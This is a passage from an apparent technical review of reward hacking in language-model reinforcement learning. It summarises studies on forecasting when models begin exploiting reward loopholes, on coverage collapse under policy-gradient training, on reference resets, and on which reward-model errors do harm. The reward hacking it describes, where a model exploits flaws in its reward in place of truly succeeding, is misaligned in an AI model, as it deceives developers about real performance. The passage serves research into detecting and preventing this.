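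The best forecasts so far come from simulating the training process. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. Runs with a higher starting rate of hacking did not always reach onset earlier, and repeated runs of the same recipe differed considerably. Their simulator tracks the probability of a correct, hacking or other response to each prompt, draws simulated responses, and updates the probabilities using patterns learned from real runs. It also learns how a hack on one prompt makes hacks on others more likely.

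Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a small model and predicted the median onset for eight unseen recipes with a larger model. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the recipe itself. However, the simulator needs training runs on the same pool of prompts and a detector that already recognises the hack, and it has no category for an exploit nobody has seen. It also predicts only when the hack will begin, so the developer would still need labels to measure the size of the reward error.

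Signs inside the model might give earlier warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used direct questions and the model's written reasoning to track whether it could assess its own correctness, recognise the gap between the training score and real success, and reason about an exploit. These abilities passed a fixed threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103 respectively, and sustained hacking began at about step 164. A developer could use such signs to decide when to buy more labels, but they don't measure the reward model's error.

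### Losing good responses while reward rises

Training can also go wrong when the reward is correct. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how easily a policy can still produce an optimal response. For a single prompt, they measure this by the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal response, which is 1 divided by the probability of drawing one.

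In one constructed example, the starting policy needs at most six draws to find the optimal response. Ordinary policy-gradient training eventually succeeds, but it first makes that response exponentially rare. To end within ε of the best possible reward, the policy must pass through a stage where the number of draws needed is exponential in 1/√ε. The average reward rises throughout training. This effect, called coverage collapse, happens even with exact gradients, so more samples would not prevent it.

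The cause is that the gradient changes each response's logit in proportion to

(current probability) × (reward − average reward).

During training, a common, fairly good response can gain probability much faster than a rare, excellent one and displace it. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty starts to counteract this only after the optimal response has become extremely rare. Best-of-N on the starting policy would have found that response in a few samples.

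Huang and colleagues show that reference resets avoid the collapse. The developer trains with a strong KL penalty for a while, makes the current policy the new reference for the penalty, and repeats. If each round comes close enough to its exact solution, the final policy's reward approaches the best possible. For most prompts, every policy along the way also stays at least half as likely as the starting policy to give an optimal response. With 100 rounds, their theorem guarantees this for at least 79% of prompts.

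The theory assumes a correct reward throughout. With a flawed reward model, the responses that resets preserve are the ones with the highest scores, which in the running example are the exploits. Each exact round multiplies the probabilities by e^(score/τ) again, so six rounds at τ = 0.2 give the same policy as one round at τ = 0.033. These six rounds are the last six rows of the checkpoint table, ending with 64% exploits. The penalty in each round limits only the distance from the previous policy, so a developer who resets the reference should keep measuring the KL divergence from the original one. (Moving the reference also accounted for most of the gain from two rounds of Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, so resets can clearly help when the reward model is good enough.)

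Coverage collapse can even protect against a flawed reward. Suppose the running example has just one response of each kind, and training follows the exact gradient with no penalty. Strong responses start out 50 times as common as exploits and grow much faster. Exploits rise to about 0.23% of the output when strong responses reach half of it, but are back near 0.1% when strong responses reach 95%, where the true reward is about 0.78. Exploits would still eventually dominate the output because they have the highest score, but only after far more training. The same reward model can therefore lead to very different reward errors, depending on how the developer optimises against it and for how long.

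### Which errors do harm

Shang and colleagues use the same gradient formula to sort reward errors by their effect on training. The most familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad response. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm if that response is common, because the policy may stall at producing it before finding anything better.

Other errors do little harm. If a response's score is wrong but below the policy's starting average, training will generally lower its probability, which is a problem mainly if the response was one of the best. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect if training is short enough (see the first section).

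Some reward model errors help training. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. When the reward model's scores matched these values, the policy moved to the mediocre response and stalled there. When the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre response −1, the policy went straight to the best one. The second reward model would look far worse than the first by mean squared error, although it trained the better policy.

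Shang and colleagues used these ideas to modify the accuracy measure so that it ignores a wrongly ordered pair if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to favour that response. In their tests with 13 reward models, the modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to pairs the policy was unlikely to produce did not consistently improve the predictions.

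One reason may be that the theory covers a single prompt with exact gradients, whereas a language model learns from many prompts at once. Deng and colleagues found that a few prompts can spread hacking to others, and an accuracy measure that scores each prompt separately misses this effect. The measure also describes the policy before training. It classifies a response as harmless if it scores below the average at the start, but it can't assess responses that appear only later.
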